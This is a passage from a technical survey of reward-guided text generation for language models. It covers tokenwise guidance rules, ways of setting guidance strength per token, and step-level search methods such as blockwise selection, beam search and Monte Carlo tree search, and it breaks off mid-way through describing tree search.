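The objective J assumes that guidance stops after the current token, when in fact it continues to the end. Reinforcement learning normally uses an objective for the whole response instead, which weighs its expected reward against the KL divergence of the complete text. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, show how the guidance rule changes as a result. The best distribution over complete responses multiplies the base probability of each one by e^{λr}. Sampling from it token by token requires the average of that factor over all the ways the base model might continue:

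$$\pi(z) \propto p(z)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r} \mid z\big]$$

Controlled Decoding uses the exponential of the expected reward, e^{λE[r|z]}, which is never larger than the expected exponential, E[e^{λr}|z], and is smaller whenever the reward is uncertain. It therefore undervalues risky tokens that could lead to success with later guidance.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.05. As λ grows, Controlled Decoding converges to the left branch, while the whole-response rule converges to the right, because strong guidance at the next choice will lead the model to the path that earns 1.

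With right-or-wrong rewards, the expected exponential is 1 + v(e^λ − 1), so a scorer that predicts the chance of success provides everything the rule needs. Both multipliers increase with v and therefore favour the same tokens, but by different amounts:

| Rule | λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenwise | 2 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Whole response | 2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Tokenwise | 10 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
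| Whole response | 10 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

At λ = 10 the whole-response rule is almost identical to Bayes' rule. Raising λ further barely changes it, but keeps moving the tokenwise rule towards always choosing the token with the highest value.

The experiments fit this pattern. Zhou and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter scorer, with λ = 10, to guide 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. They tested them on two benchmarks that the leading models of 2026 have largely solved.

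| Base model and benchmark | Unguided | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH-500 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was slightly more accurate throughout and diverged much less from the base model. The accuracy gap may not come from the expected exponential alone, because Q♯ also trains its scorer differently. It uses a classification loss instead of squared error, and it adds a second round of training on text that is generated with guidance at first and then by the base model alone, so that the scorer is trained on the kinds of prefixes that guidance produces. On validation problems, the classification loss and the second round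 each added between 0.9 and 2.0 points, about as much as the whole accuracy gap between the methods.

A scorer of the same size also raised the much larger Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH-500, and a 3-billion-parameter scorer raised it to 64.1%. With the older Llama 3 70B, the smaller scorer added only 0.8 points.

### Scoring text that stops in mid-step

All of these rules need a meaningful score after every token, but the PRM training loss usually includes only the scores at the ends of steps. The training code in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, masks the network's outputs at all other tokens.

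When the program compares "6" with "8" after "32 ÷ 4 =", the PRM's scores may happen to be informative, but a low training loss does not guarantee this. Adding a line break after each candidate would help only when that candidate completes the step. Correctness also differs from value, since every prefix has a value, but a PRM trained on correctness labels has nothing to judge in a fragment such as "so the".

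Reward models for complete responses have the same gap. They usually learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Their Bradley–Terry loss has the same form as HSRM's loss for pairs of right and wrong solutions, and it contains only the scores of finished responses. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that two reward models can therefore agree on every finished response, and have exactly the same loss, while giving completely different scores to prefixes. In the paper's counterexample, a model returns zero for every unfinished response and the right score at the last token. Adding λ times this score to the logits changes nothing until the last token, when the rest of the response is already written.

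A later experiment shows that real reward models come close to what the theorem says could happen. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on preference pairs. The models identified the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when given both full responses, but 48% to 60% of the time when given only the first half of each. Guessing would give 50%.

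To fix this, Rashid and colleagues' method, PARGS, trains the scorer directly on prefixes. It cuts both responses in a pair to the same length and trains the scorer to prefer the beginning of the preferred response. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores reflects how often a response that starts with the first prefix is preferred to one that starts with the second. The resulting guidance is not equivalent to any single fine-tuned model, because each prefix length implies a slightly different target distribution.

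A separate reward model gave PARGS's summaries of Reddit posts an average score of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for those from ARGS, an earlier method that scores prefixes with a full-response reward model. On dialogue, PARGS averaged −0.88 and ARGS averaged −0.97, a difference well within the standard error of 0.19. Neither task involves mathematical reasoning.

Nikulkov instead adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. One pulls the score at each token towards the final score, as in regression on final rewards. The other pulls it towards the score at the next token, a one-sample version of the CD-Q target. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from half-responses rose to 88.9%, without falling on full responses, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rose only to 57.6%. Scores that are coherent across tokens can still be inaccurate. A version trained on mathematics with only final-answer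 labels scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, far below the 78.3 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

Even a perfectly trained prefix scorer can mislead if it averages over the wrong continuations. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, find this problem in both PARGS and Controlled Decoding. PARGS can undervalue the start of the best response if the training data contains more bad continuations of it than good ones. For Controlled Decoding, they imagine one prefix that the base model continues to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another that always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding scores the second prefix higher, although only the first can lead to a reward of 6. They propose valuing each prefix by its best continuation instead.

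That is an improvement only if later guidance finds the best continuation reliably enough; otherwise, the safe prefix is better. The expected exponential accounts for this through λ. In this example, it favours the safe prefix when λ is below about 0.34 and the risky one when λ is higher.

### The cost of scoring every candidate

A scorer that reads the prefix with one candidate token appended needs a separate call for each candidate. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, so scoring all of them this way is impractical. Wu identifies these repeated calls as the main limitation of token-level methods.

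To limit computation, methods usually score only a shortlist of tokens. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) scores the k tokens that the base model rates most probable, and PARGS does the same with k = 10. The added computation depends on the relative sizes of the models. Rashid and colleagues estimate that ten calls to a small scorer add 47% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter base model, but 430% to that of GPT2-large, which is closer to the scorer in size. Best-of-10 adds 900% in either case. A shortlist also loses part of tokenwise guidance's advantage over blockwise selection, because with k = 10 it cannot promote a good token that the base model ranks eleventh.

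A scorer can instead read the prefix once and return a number for every token in the vocabulary, just as a language model returns a logit for each. Mudgal and colleagues describe tokenwise sampling in this form, with one scorer call per generated token. Rashid and colleagues (2025) compared FaRMA, a scorer of this kind, with a version of Controlled Decoding that scores ten candidates separately. FaRMA made about 53 scorer calls per summary, and Controlled Decoding made about 603. Generating 100 summaries took 5 minutes with FaRMA, 29 with Controlled Decoding and 2 with the base model alone.

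Scoring the whole vocabulary at once may reduce accuracy a little. When Zhou and colleagues tried both designs, the scorer that read each candidate was better by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH. They suggest that this scorer benefits from more computation per token.

### Using a small language model as the scorer

A language model already assigns a number to every possible next token, so it can serve as a one-pass scorer without any change to its architecture. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, a method first released in 2024, define the reward of a response as the sum of its token log-probabilities under a second language model, π_r:

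$$r(y) = \sum_t \ln \pi_r(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The second model trains on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes this sum up for preferred responses and down for the others. During generation, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities:

$$\pi(z) \propto p(z)\,\pi_r(z)^{1/\beta}$$

The exponent 1/β has the same role as λ. If π_r gave the three tokens in the earlier example probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the guided probabilities with β = 1 would be 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10.

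Xu and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to be a log-probability excludes nothing important. Any reward function can take this form after subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt, and the subtraction doesn't change which distribution over complete responses is best. But the token-by-token sampler only approximates that distribution, because it rescales the probabilities to sum to one after every token instead of once for the whole response.

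GenARM generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds with a base model and a scorer of 7 billion parameters each. Transfer-Q, which drafts a continuation for each of ten candidates before choosing one, took 130.5 seconds. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses to those of ARGS in 65% of comparisons and preferred ARGS in 26%. Guiding a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter scorer recovered more than 70% of the improvement from fine-tuning the larger model on preferences. These tests covered general helpfulness and safety, and Xu and colleagues left mathematics and coding to future work.

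*Universal Reasoner* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026; first released in May 2025) applies the same idea to reasoning. It also adds a small model's log-probabilities to those of a frozen base model, but trains the small model on checkable answers instead of preferences. For each problem, the two models together write a group of responses, and a program checks the final answers. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then changes only the small model's weights to make the tokens of above-average responses more likely. Because the combined models write the training responses, the small model learns to correct the same distribution that is sampled from at inference.

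Kim and colleagues averaged accuracy over GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and two other mathematics benchmarks, at a temperature of 0.6:

| Set-up | Llama 3.2 3B, guided by a 1B model | Qwen2.5 3B, guided by a 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| With the small model, untrained | 25.5% | 35.2% |
| With the small model, trained | 33.3% | 42.7% |
| Base model fully fine-tuned | 25.4% | 40.3% |

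The "untrained" small model had not yet had this reinforcement learning. The pair that included it improved by at most 1.5 points, so combining two models explains little of the gain. The guided model's lead over fine-tuning depends partly on the temperature. On MATH-500, the fine-tuned Llama model scored 36.1% when sampling at temperature 0.6 and 42.4% when it always took the most probable token. The guided model scored 48.8% and 49.2%, respectively.

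The trained modules also helped larger models not used in their training, though by much less. The average rose from 33.7% to 35.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 51.1% to 53.6% for Qwen2.5 14B, compared with gains of about nine points on the original base models. The two models must divide text into the same tokens, or their vocabularies must first be aligned, because the program adds their logits entry by entry.

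The small model can be one already trained to reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on reasoning traces, averaged 32.8% by itself. Adding its logits to those of Qwen2.5 3B gave an average of 43.7% without further training and 46.9% with further training.

Running the second model increased the time per token from 0.026 to 0.041 seconds. Speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens with little compute and then checks them together, reduced this to 0.028 seconds.

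## Setting the strength of guidance at each token

The simplest choice is to use the same guidance strength, λ, throughout a response. In the earlier three-token example, A, B and C had values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. Raising λ changes that one token choice as follows:

| λ | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
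| 5 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Each additional unit of reward requires more divergence as λ grows. Raising λ from 0 to 2 increases expected reward by 0.11 and divergence by 0.11 nats, while raising it from 5 to 10 increases expected reward by 0.07 and divergence by 0.46 nats. When guidance is weak, the divergence is roughly λ²/2 times the variance of the values under the base model, so halving λ reduces the divergence to about a quarter. At λ = 1, the divergence is 0.03 nats.

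The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at its tokens. A response of 200 tokens at 0.11 nats each would diverge by 22 nats, more than twice the level above which Mudgal and colleagues expect significant overfitting to the reward. Most tokens add much less than 0.11 nats, either because the base model already gives them a probability close to 1 or because the candidates have similar values.

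Scoring errors add up too. Suppose the base model gives a correct digit a probability of 0.98 and a wrong one 0.02, and the scorer scores the wrong digit 0.5 higher than the correct one. With λ = 2, the wrong digit's probability rises to 0.05, and with λ = 10 it rises to 0.75. If the scorer made this mistake at 20 tokens in a solution, even λ = 2 would raise the chance of at least one wrong digit from 33% to 66%.

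With exact values there would be little reason to vary λ. The guidance rule multiplies the base probabilities, so it already has little effect where one token dominates, and it has none where all the candidates are equally good. The argument for varying λ is that scorers make mistakes and every call to them takes computation. (Methods that select whole steps control strength differently, through the number of candidates and the length of each block.)

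### Steering only where the base model is uncertain

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* switches guidance on only when the base model is unsure of the next token. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_z p(z)\ln p(z)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain. It is 0.10 for the digit above, 0.90 for the three-token example and 1.10 for an even split among three tokens. The program applies the usual rule at full strength if the entropy H exceeds a threshold, and samples from the base model otherwise. The best threshold was close to 1.0 for most models and tasks, so of these three cases only the even split would receive guidance.

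The experiments concern preference alignment, meaning how helpful, harmless and honest the responses are. A first test compared ways of choosing which tokens to steer, on harmful and ordinary requests. Steering random tokens did worse than steering uncertain ones, so the benefit doesn't come merely from steering fewer tokens. Steering only the start of the response worked fairly well on harmful requests, where the uncertain tokens cluster early, but poorly on ordinary requests, where they are spread throughout.

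In the main experiments, results were usually best when guidance steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. The scores below come from a reward model that was not used for guidance. Its scale has no fixed limits, so only differences within a row are meaningful.

| Base model and requests | Unguided | Every token steered | Uncertain tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 |
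| Qwen3 4B, harmful | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |

Steering fewer tokens worked about as well as steering all of them on harmful requests, and better on ordinary requests for the Qwen3 models. GPT-4o rated 100 responses per benchmark on a ten-point scale, and its ratings showed a similar pattern, with gains of 0.08 to 0.51 points on ordinary requests. Some of the apparent advantage may come from comparing full steering, which is one end of the threshold range, with the best threshold in that range. However, the best threshold was stable across models, which is evidence against this.

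The saving in computation is clearer. With a scorer as large as the base model and ten candidates per token, steering takes about ten times the computation of ordinary decoding if applied to every token, and about twice if applied to a fifth of them.

Sparse steering also allowed stronger guidance. When the program steered every token, raising the strength often failed to help, and it clearly hurt both Qwen3 models on ordinary requests. Steering fewer tokens at higher strengths gave better results than full steering could reach. This may be because strong guidance does the most damage where the base model was confident and right, as in the digit example.

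The scorer in these experiments learned from final rewards, using a loss that ties only the average of its token scores to the reward. A response with a reward of 6 fits equally well if every token scores 6 or if half score 0 and half score 12. The individual scores therefore need not be values in the sense the guidance rule requires. But when the researchers inserted nonsense, filler or repetition into responses, the scorer rated the damaged passage well below the rest in 84% to 93% of cases. The scores seem to measure local quality more than expected reward.

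### Scaling strength by the margin between two tokens

A gate is all or nothing, but the strength can also vary smoothly. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, set it from the gap between the two most probable tokens. Their method has no reward model. It applies to looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. The prediction after the first pass is weaker than the one after the last, and guidance pushes further in the direction in which the model was already moving:

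$$\ell' = \ell_{\text{last}} + \omega\,(\ell_{\text{last}} - \ell_{\text{first}})$$

Here ℓ stands for the logits and ω plays the part of λ. This is a contrastive signal, since it comes from the difference between two predictions and contains no judgement of whether a token leads to a right answer. The adaptive rule is

$$\omega = \omega_{\max}\big[1-(p_1-p_2)\big]$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities in the unguided prediction. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the strength is 70% of the maximum. For the 0.98 digit it is 4%.

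Liu and colleagues tested the method on reasoning. The table shows accuracy for a single sampled solution, averaged over OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad problems) and AIME 2024 and 2025, which are too easy for the leading models of 2026.

| Model | Unguided | Fixed ω | Change | Maximum ω with scaling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 50.4% | 0.5 | +5.3 | 1.0 | +6.2 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 58.5% | 0.5 | +6.7 | 1.5 | +7.3 |
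| Looped-Qwen3 4B | 62.1% | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.5 | −1.7 |

Guidance at a fixed strength produced most of the gain on the Ouro models, and adapting the strength at each token added less than one point. On Looped-Qwen3, both methods lowered accuracy, and adaptive strength lowered it more. But the chance that at least one of ten solutions was right rose by 1.9 points with fixed strength and 3.2 points with adaptive strength. Guidance may have made that model's solutions more varied but each one slightly less reliable.

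Guidance had to be weaker for long outputs than for single decisions. In multiple-choice tests, which compare the likelihoods of a few given answers, a wide range of fixed strengths worked, with a peak near 0.5. For code and worked answers to easier questions, Liu and colleagues settled on 0.2 to 0.3, though 0.4 to 0.5 worked for the competition problems above. Much stronger guidance lowered accuracy because each altered token becomes part of the prefix for all later ones. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Ouro 1.4B dropped by 8 points at ω = 0.8 and by 20 points at ω = 1.0.

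With margin scaling, maximum strengths of 0.5 to 1.0 still produced gains. These figures overstate the difference, because guidance reaches its maximum strength only at an exact tie and falls to a fifth of that when one token leads by 0.8.

Guidance helped most on multiple-choice questions where the model was least confident. Liu and colleagues sorted science questions into five equal groups by the model's confidence. A strength of 0.5 added between 6.4 and 13.3 points in the least confident group and at most 0.4 in the most confident one. Doubling the strength reduced the gain in the least confident group, from 6.4 to 3.9 points for Ouro 1.4B. Margin scaling does not prevent this overshoot, because it applies the most strength to these close decisions.

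### Gating on the guide's own confidence

When a base model is uncertain about a token, the guide may be uncertain too. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, found an extreme case in MARA, an existing method in which an agent with 4 million parameters accepts or rejects each token that a far larger base model proposes. After a rejection, the agent considers the next most probable token. On both safety and general prompts, the agent's entropy stayed close to ln 2 (0.69 nats), the maximum for a two-way decision, which means that most of its decisions were nearly even splits between accepting and rejecting.

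Their method, TUSA, consults the agent only when it is relatively confident and the token is an informative word. It measures confidence as

$$C = \ln 2 - H_{\text{agent}}$$

which is zero for an even split and 0.37 when the agent leans 90 to 10. It then multiplies C by a rarity score between 0 and 1, which is close to zero for words such as "the". The agent gets a say if the product reaches a set multiple of its average over recent tokens. Because this threshold follows the recent average, the gate can still open on some tokens when the agent is unsure from beginning to end.

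TUSA bypassed about half the tokens. Zhu and colleagues compared it with MARA on three safety benchmarks with five base models, using automated judges of helpfulness and harmlessness. TUSA scored higher on overall preference in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but this measure combines the two qualities. In the comparison with the largest overall gain, 15.6 points, TUSA led by 36.2 points in helpfulness and trailed by 5.5 points in harmlessness. With the three Mistral models, TUSA's responses were less harmless than MARA's in eight of nine comparisons, by as much as 19.6 points. With the two Llama models, they were more harmless in five of six.

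For the Mistral models, the gate had much the same effect as weaker guidance. It restored helpfulness, with some loss of safety. That may be a good trade, but an operator who installed the guide for safety would want to know about the loss.

### Blending the two models' predictions

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, studied guides that are themselves language models. They started from Nudging, which lets a small chat model choose the next token whenever the base model's top token has a probability below 0.4. They paired nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and tested them on six benchmarks of arithmetic, general knowledge, truthfulness and safety.

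Some pairs of guide and base model performed worse than the base model alone. Qwen guides failed with Qwen base models on all six benchmarks and had mixed results with the other families, while Llama and Gemma guides succeeded more often. The share of the guide's proposed tokens that appeared among the base model's top 50 did not predict performance on any benchmark, which is evidence against the explanation that guidance fails when the guide proposes tokens the base model rates as unlikely.

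How often the guide intervened was more informative. Pairs in which the guide chose more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues explain this as a cascade in which the guide does poorly on the same passages as the base model, proposes a bad token, and leaves the base model with a prefix that makes it uncertain again. Limiting the guide to 15% of tokens lowered GSM8K accuracy for all four pairs tested, for example from 54% to 46% when Qwen guided Gemma. A high rate seems to be a symptom of a poor match, and checking it before running a full evaluation takes little compute.

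Their own method, BlendIn, keeps the 0.4 threshold but mixes the two models' probabilities instead of handing over the choice. The guide's weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{\hat p_g}{\hat p_b+\hat p_g} + 0.1\,p_b(t_g)$$

with a maximum of 1. Here p̂_g and p̂_b are the highest probabilities that the guide and the base model give to any token, and p_b(t_g) is the base model's probability for the guide's favourite. Suppose the guide gives its favourite 0.9, while the base model gives that token 0.2 and its own favourite 0.35. The guide's weight is then 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. If the guide's top probability were also 0.35, its weight would still be 0.52. The program picks the token with the highest blended probability.

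Because this rule weights guides by confidence, a guide that is confidently wrong still gets most of the weight. On samples of 100 questions, BlendIn appeared to help the weakest pairs, raising GSM8K accuracy from 27% to 31% when Qwen guided Llama. On the full test set, however, both methods scored 29%, and two other pairs also showed no change. Gains on truthfulness and safety were at most two percentage points and within the margin of error. The Qwen–Llama results are also inconsistent, since GSM8K accuracy was 12% with the same defaults in a separate test of the settings. Overall, there is better evidence that some guides do harm than that BlendIn prevents it.

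### Setting a weight from a safety limit

All of these rules need someone to choose a threshold or a maximum by trial. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive one weight from a stated limit instead. Their method, LARA, uses two scorers, one for helpfulness (r) and one for harm (c), and combines them as

$$r_\mu = r - \mu c$$

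The paper calls the weight λ, but this report uses μ to distinguish it from guidance strength. The weight sets how much harm counts relative to helpfulness, and it stays the same for every token and prompt.

An operator sets a limit on the average harm score. LARA then maximizes helpfulness, minus a penalty for KL divergence, while staying within that limit. For any given μ, the best distribution follows the whole-response rule, with the combined score as the reward. Raising μ never increases the average harm under that distribution, so a binary search finds the μ at which harm meets the limit. If the limit is already met at μ = 0, no harm penalty is needed.

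To estimate the averages, Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts from the base model and reweighted them for each trial value of μ. They used a deliberately high estimate in case the calibration prompts differed from those used in practice. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, tightening the limit from −3.5 to −4 raised μ from 0.07 to 0.61. A limit of −4.5 raised μ to 17.4, and no value of μ could meet a limit of −5. In each feasible case, best-of-20 selection with the combined score kept average harm within the limit.

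The derivation applies to complete responses, so in tokenwise guidance μ is only a heuristic. It determines what the guidance favours, but not how strongly the combined score is weighted against the base model's probabilities. That strength is a separate setting, which Chittepu and colleagues fixed at 2. With the Llama model, all three tokenwise methods they tried produced less helpful but also less harmful responses than the unguided model, according to separate reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini rated one of the three methods, CD-Q from Controlled Decoding, more favourably.

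### Whether uncertainty finds the tokens that matter

Gates based on the base model's entropy or margin rest on the assumption that the model's uncertain choices are the ones that affect the outcome. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices affect the outcome in mathematical reasoning. They took 500 problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one solution to each, they picked a position among the 5% with the highest entropy. They used 128 rollouts to estimate the value of each candidate token with a probability of at least 1%.

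On average, the best candidate at a position succeeded 7.3 percentage points more often than the worst, and in a tenth of cases the gap exceeded 14.1 points. The true gaps are probably smaller. Each position had about five candidates, and if all five had the same success rate of 90%, chance alone would still produce an average gap of about 6 points with 128 continuations each. So many high-entropy choices may make little difference, such as a choice between two ways of wording the same step.

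However, some of the differences are real, because they can be predicted. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on the base model's internal activations after each candidate and tested them on held-out problems. The best probes ranked candidates more accurately than the base model's own probabilities did. When the probes guided token choices during generation, individual continuations were correct more often, and groups of several were more likely to include a correct one. The base model evidently has information about which token is better that its next-token probabilities don't fully reflect.

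The main dataset contains only high-entropy positions, and a second covers the next 10% down, so neither can show that confident tokens matter less. In the bakery problem, a base model that gave the wrong token "6" a probability of 0.5 and "8" a probability of 0.4 would be near the entropy threshold, and guidance might correct the mistake. If the model gave "6" a probability of 0.95, its entropy would be too low to trigger guidance, and the mistake would remain. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* acknowledges that uncertain tokens are not always important and that some confident ones have large effects later.

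None of these experiments used a scorer trained on step labels to vary the strength of guidance token by token. The entropy gate, TUSA and LARA concern preference alignment. The reasoning results come from a contrastive signal, small chat models, and probes that choose between tokens at selected positions. A fair test on reasoning would use the same step-level scorer to compare a gate with a constant λ at equal total KL divergence, so that the gate could not do better merely by steering less. The scorer would also need to work partway through a line, where uncertain tokens can occur.

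## Searching over candidate steps

Most methods that use step-level scorers score a candidate step only after the base model has completed it. This places the scores at the same points in the text as the scorer's training labels. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) describes the base model as proposing steps and the PRM as determining which of them receive more computation.

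Scoring whole steps also takes fewer calls to the scorer than scoring individual tokens. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu et al., 2025) reports an average of 18 steps per solution on MATH-500, so scoring four candidates per step takes 72 calls. For a 400-token solution, tokenwise guidance takes 4,000 calls with a ten-token shortlist, or 400 with a scorer that rates the whole vocabulary at once. The disadvantage of sampling four candidates per step is that the base model writes about four times as much text as the program keeps.

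### Blockwise selection

The simplest algorithm follows a single path. Mudgal and colleagues use blocks of M tokens, but a block can also be a step.

1. Sample K continuations of the current prefix from the base model.
2. Score the prefix with each continuation appended.
3. Append the highest-scoring continuation and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the chosen continuation ends the response.

For the same K, blockwise selection generates about as much text as best-of-K, but it needs only one good continuation at each stage rather than one response that is good throughout. Suppose a solution has four steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. With a perfect scorer, best-of-4 would succeed 23% of the time and blockwise selection with K = 4 would succeed 77% of the time. Users can also start reading after the first block is selected, whereas best-of-K has to finish all K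 responses before showing anything.

### Beam search

Blockwise selection cannot undo a bad choice. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several paths. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) sets out the usual form, with N candidates at each stage and b surviving paths:

1. Sample N first steps.
2. Score every path.
3. Keep the b highest-scoring paths.
4. Sample N/b next steps from each of them, which again gives N candidates.
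5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the paths end or reach a length limit, then choose among the finished solutions.

The number b is usually called the beam width, and N/b is the number of expansions per beam. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) use "beam width" for the number of expansions instead, so the term may refer to different settings in different papers. To choose a final answer, they add up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and return the one with the largest total.

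*From Correctness to Utility* (2026) tested N from 4 to 100, with beams of 10, 25 and 50 at the largest budget. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept four paths and expanded each into 4, 8 or 12. It tested several scorers with one base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the results depended heavily on the scorer. With 12 expansions, the paper's 4-billion-parameter scorer beat one trained only on final outcomes by 4.9% on MATH-500, and a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did much worse than either.

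The following search on the bakery problem, with N = 4 and b = 2, shows how beam search can lose a good path. The scores are invented. The right answer is 24 dollars.

| Stage | Path | Newest step | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. | 0.90 | yes |
| 1 | B | 6 × 12 ÷ 4 = 18 bags. | 0.80 | yes |
| 1 | C | Let x be the number of bags, so 4x + 40 = 6 × 12. | 0.70 | no |
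| 1 | D | 6 + 12 = 18 rolls. | 0.10 | no |
| 2 | A1 | 72 − 40 = 32 rolls, which fill 6 bags. | 0.60 | yes |
| 2 | A2 | 72 − 40 = 22 rolls left. | 0.30 | no |
| 2 | B1 | 18 × 3 = 54 dollars. | 0.45 | yes |
| 2 | B2 | 18 − 4 = 14 bags. | 0.20 | no |

Path A1 continues to an answer of 18 dollars, and B1 has already ended at 54. Path C started in an unusual but valid way. Its next step would have been "4x = 32, so x = 8", which would have scored 0.95, but the search had already dropped C in favour of B, which leaves out the rolls sold loose. Keeping three paths would have kept C in the search but required two more samples per stage.

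He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, analyse such losses mathematically. Their beam search works token by token and ranks paths by the base model's likelihood, which it estimates from samples. They use a reward model only to choose among the finished responses. They construct a case in which the right token has probability 1/C at every position, and a search with up to C²/16 samples per prefix loses the right path at least half the time. For C = 50, that is 156 samples. The search overestimates the probability of rare tokens that happen to appear in the sample, so it keeps them instead of the right one.

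Dropping candidates that appear too rarely reduces the number of samples needed, which then grows almost in proportion to C. This result assumes that the right path is more likely than every rival at every length. Without that assumption, He and colleagues describe a case in which a beam of one loses the right path at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The same failure can occur with a PRM, because drawing more samples does not help if the PRM ranks the right path too low.

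Beam search also requires more of the scorer than blockwise selection does. As *Linking Process to Outcome* points out, beam search compares both steps that continue the same prefix and paths that share no steps. A scorer that ranks continuations of one prefix well can still rank separate paths poorly if its scores tend to be higher for some prefixes than for others.

### Combining step scores into a path score

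A PRM returns one score per step, so the search needs a rule for turning the scores of a path into one number. The choice can change which path wins. Suppose one path has six steps that each score 0.90, and another has three steps that score 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97:

| Rule | Six-step path | Three-step path |
|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.53 | 0.55 |
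| Average | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The last score ignores the doubtful middle step, while the minimum depends on it entirely. The product penalises length, which makes no difference between paths with the same number of steps but puts a long path at a disadvantage against one that finished early.

Zhang and colleagues found that the best rule depends on the source of the training labels. The last score also worked best for Snell and colleagues, who trained their PRM on rollouts. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the product of the step scores with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose training labels had to be approved by a judge.

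### Lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search

Lookahead tries to correct misleading scores by checking where a step leads. Snell and colleagues replace the scoring stage of beam search with the following:

1. From each candidate, let the base model write up to k further steps at temperature 0.
2. Score the last of these steps.
3. Use that score to rank the original candidate.

In the bakery search, one step of lookahead would have raised C's score from 0.70 to 0.95 and kept it in the beam. Looking k steps ahead takes N × (k + 1) samples instead of N, so looking three steps ahead quadruples the number of samples. With the same number of samples, lookahead generally did worse than the other methods that Snell and colleagues tried.

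Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the paths that beam search would throw away, so it can return to them. Each node of the tree is a partial solution, and each branch is a possible next step. The search repeats four operations:

1. *Selection.* Start at the prompt and follow the most promising branch at each node until reaching a node without branches.
2. *Expansion.* Sample several next steps from the base model and add them to the tree.
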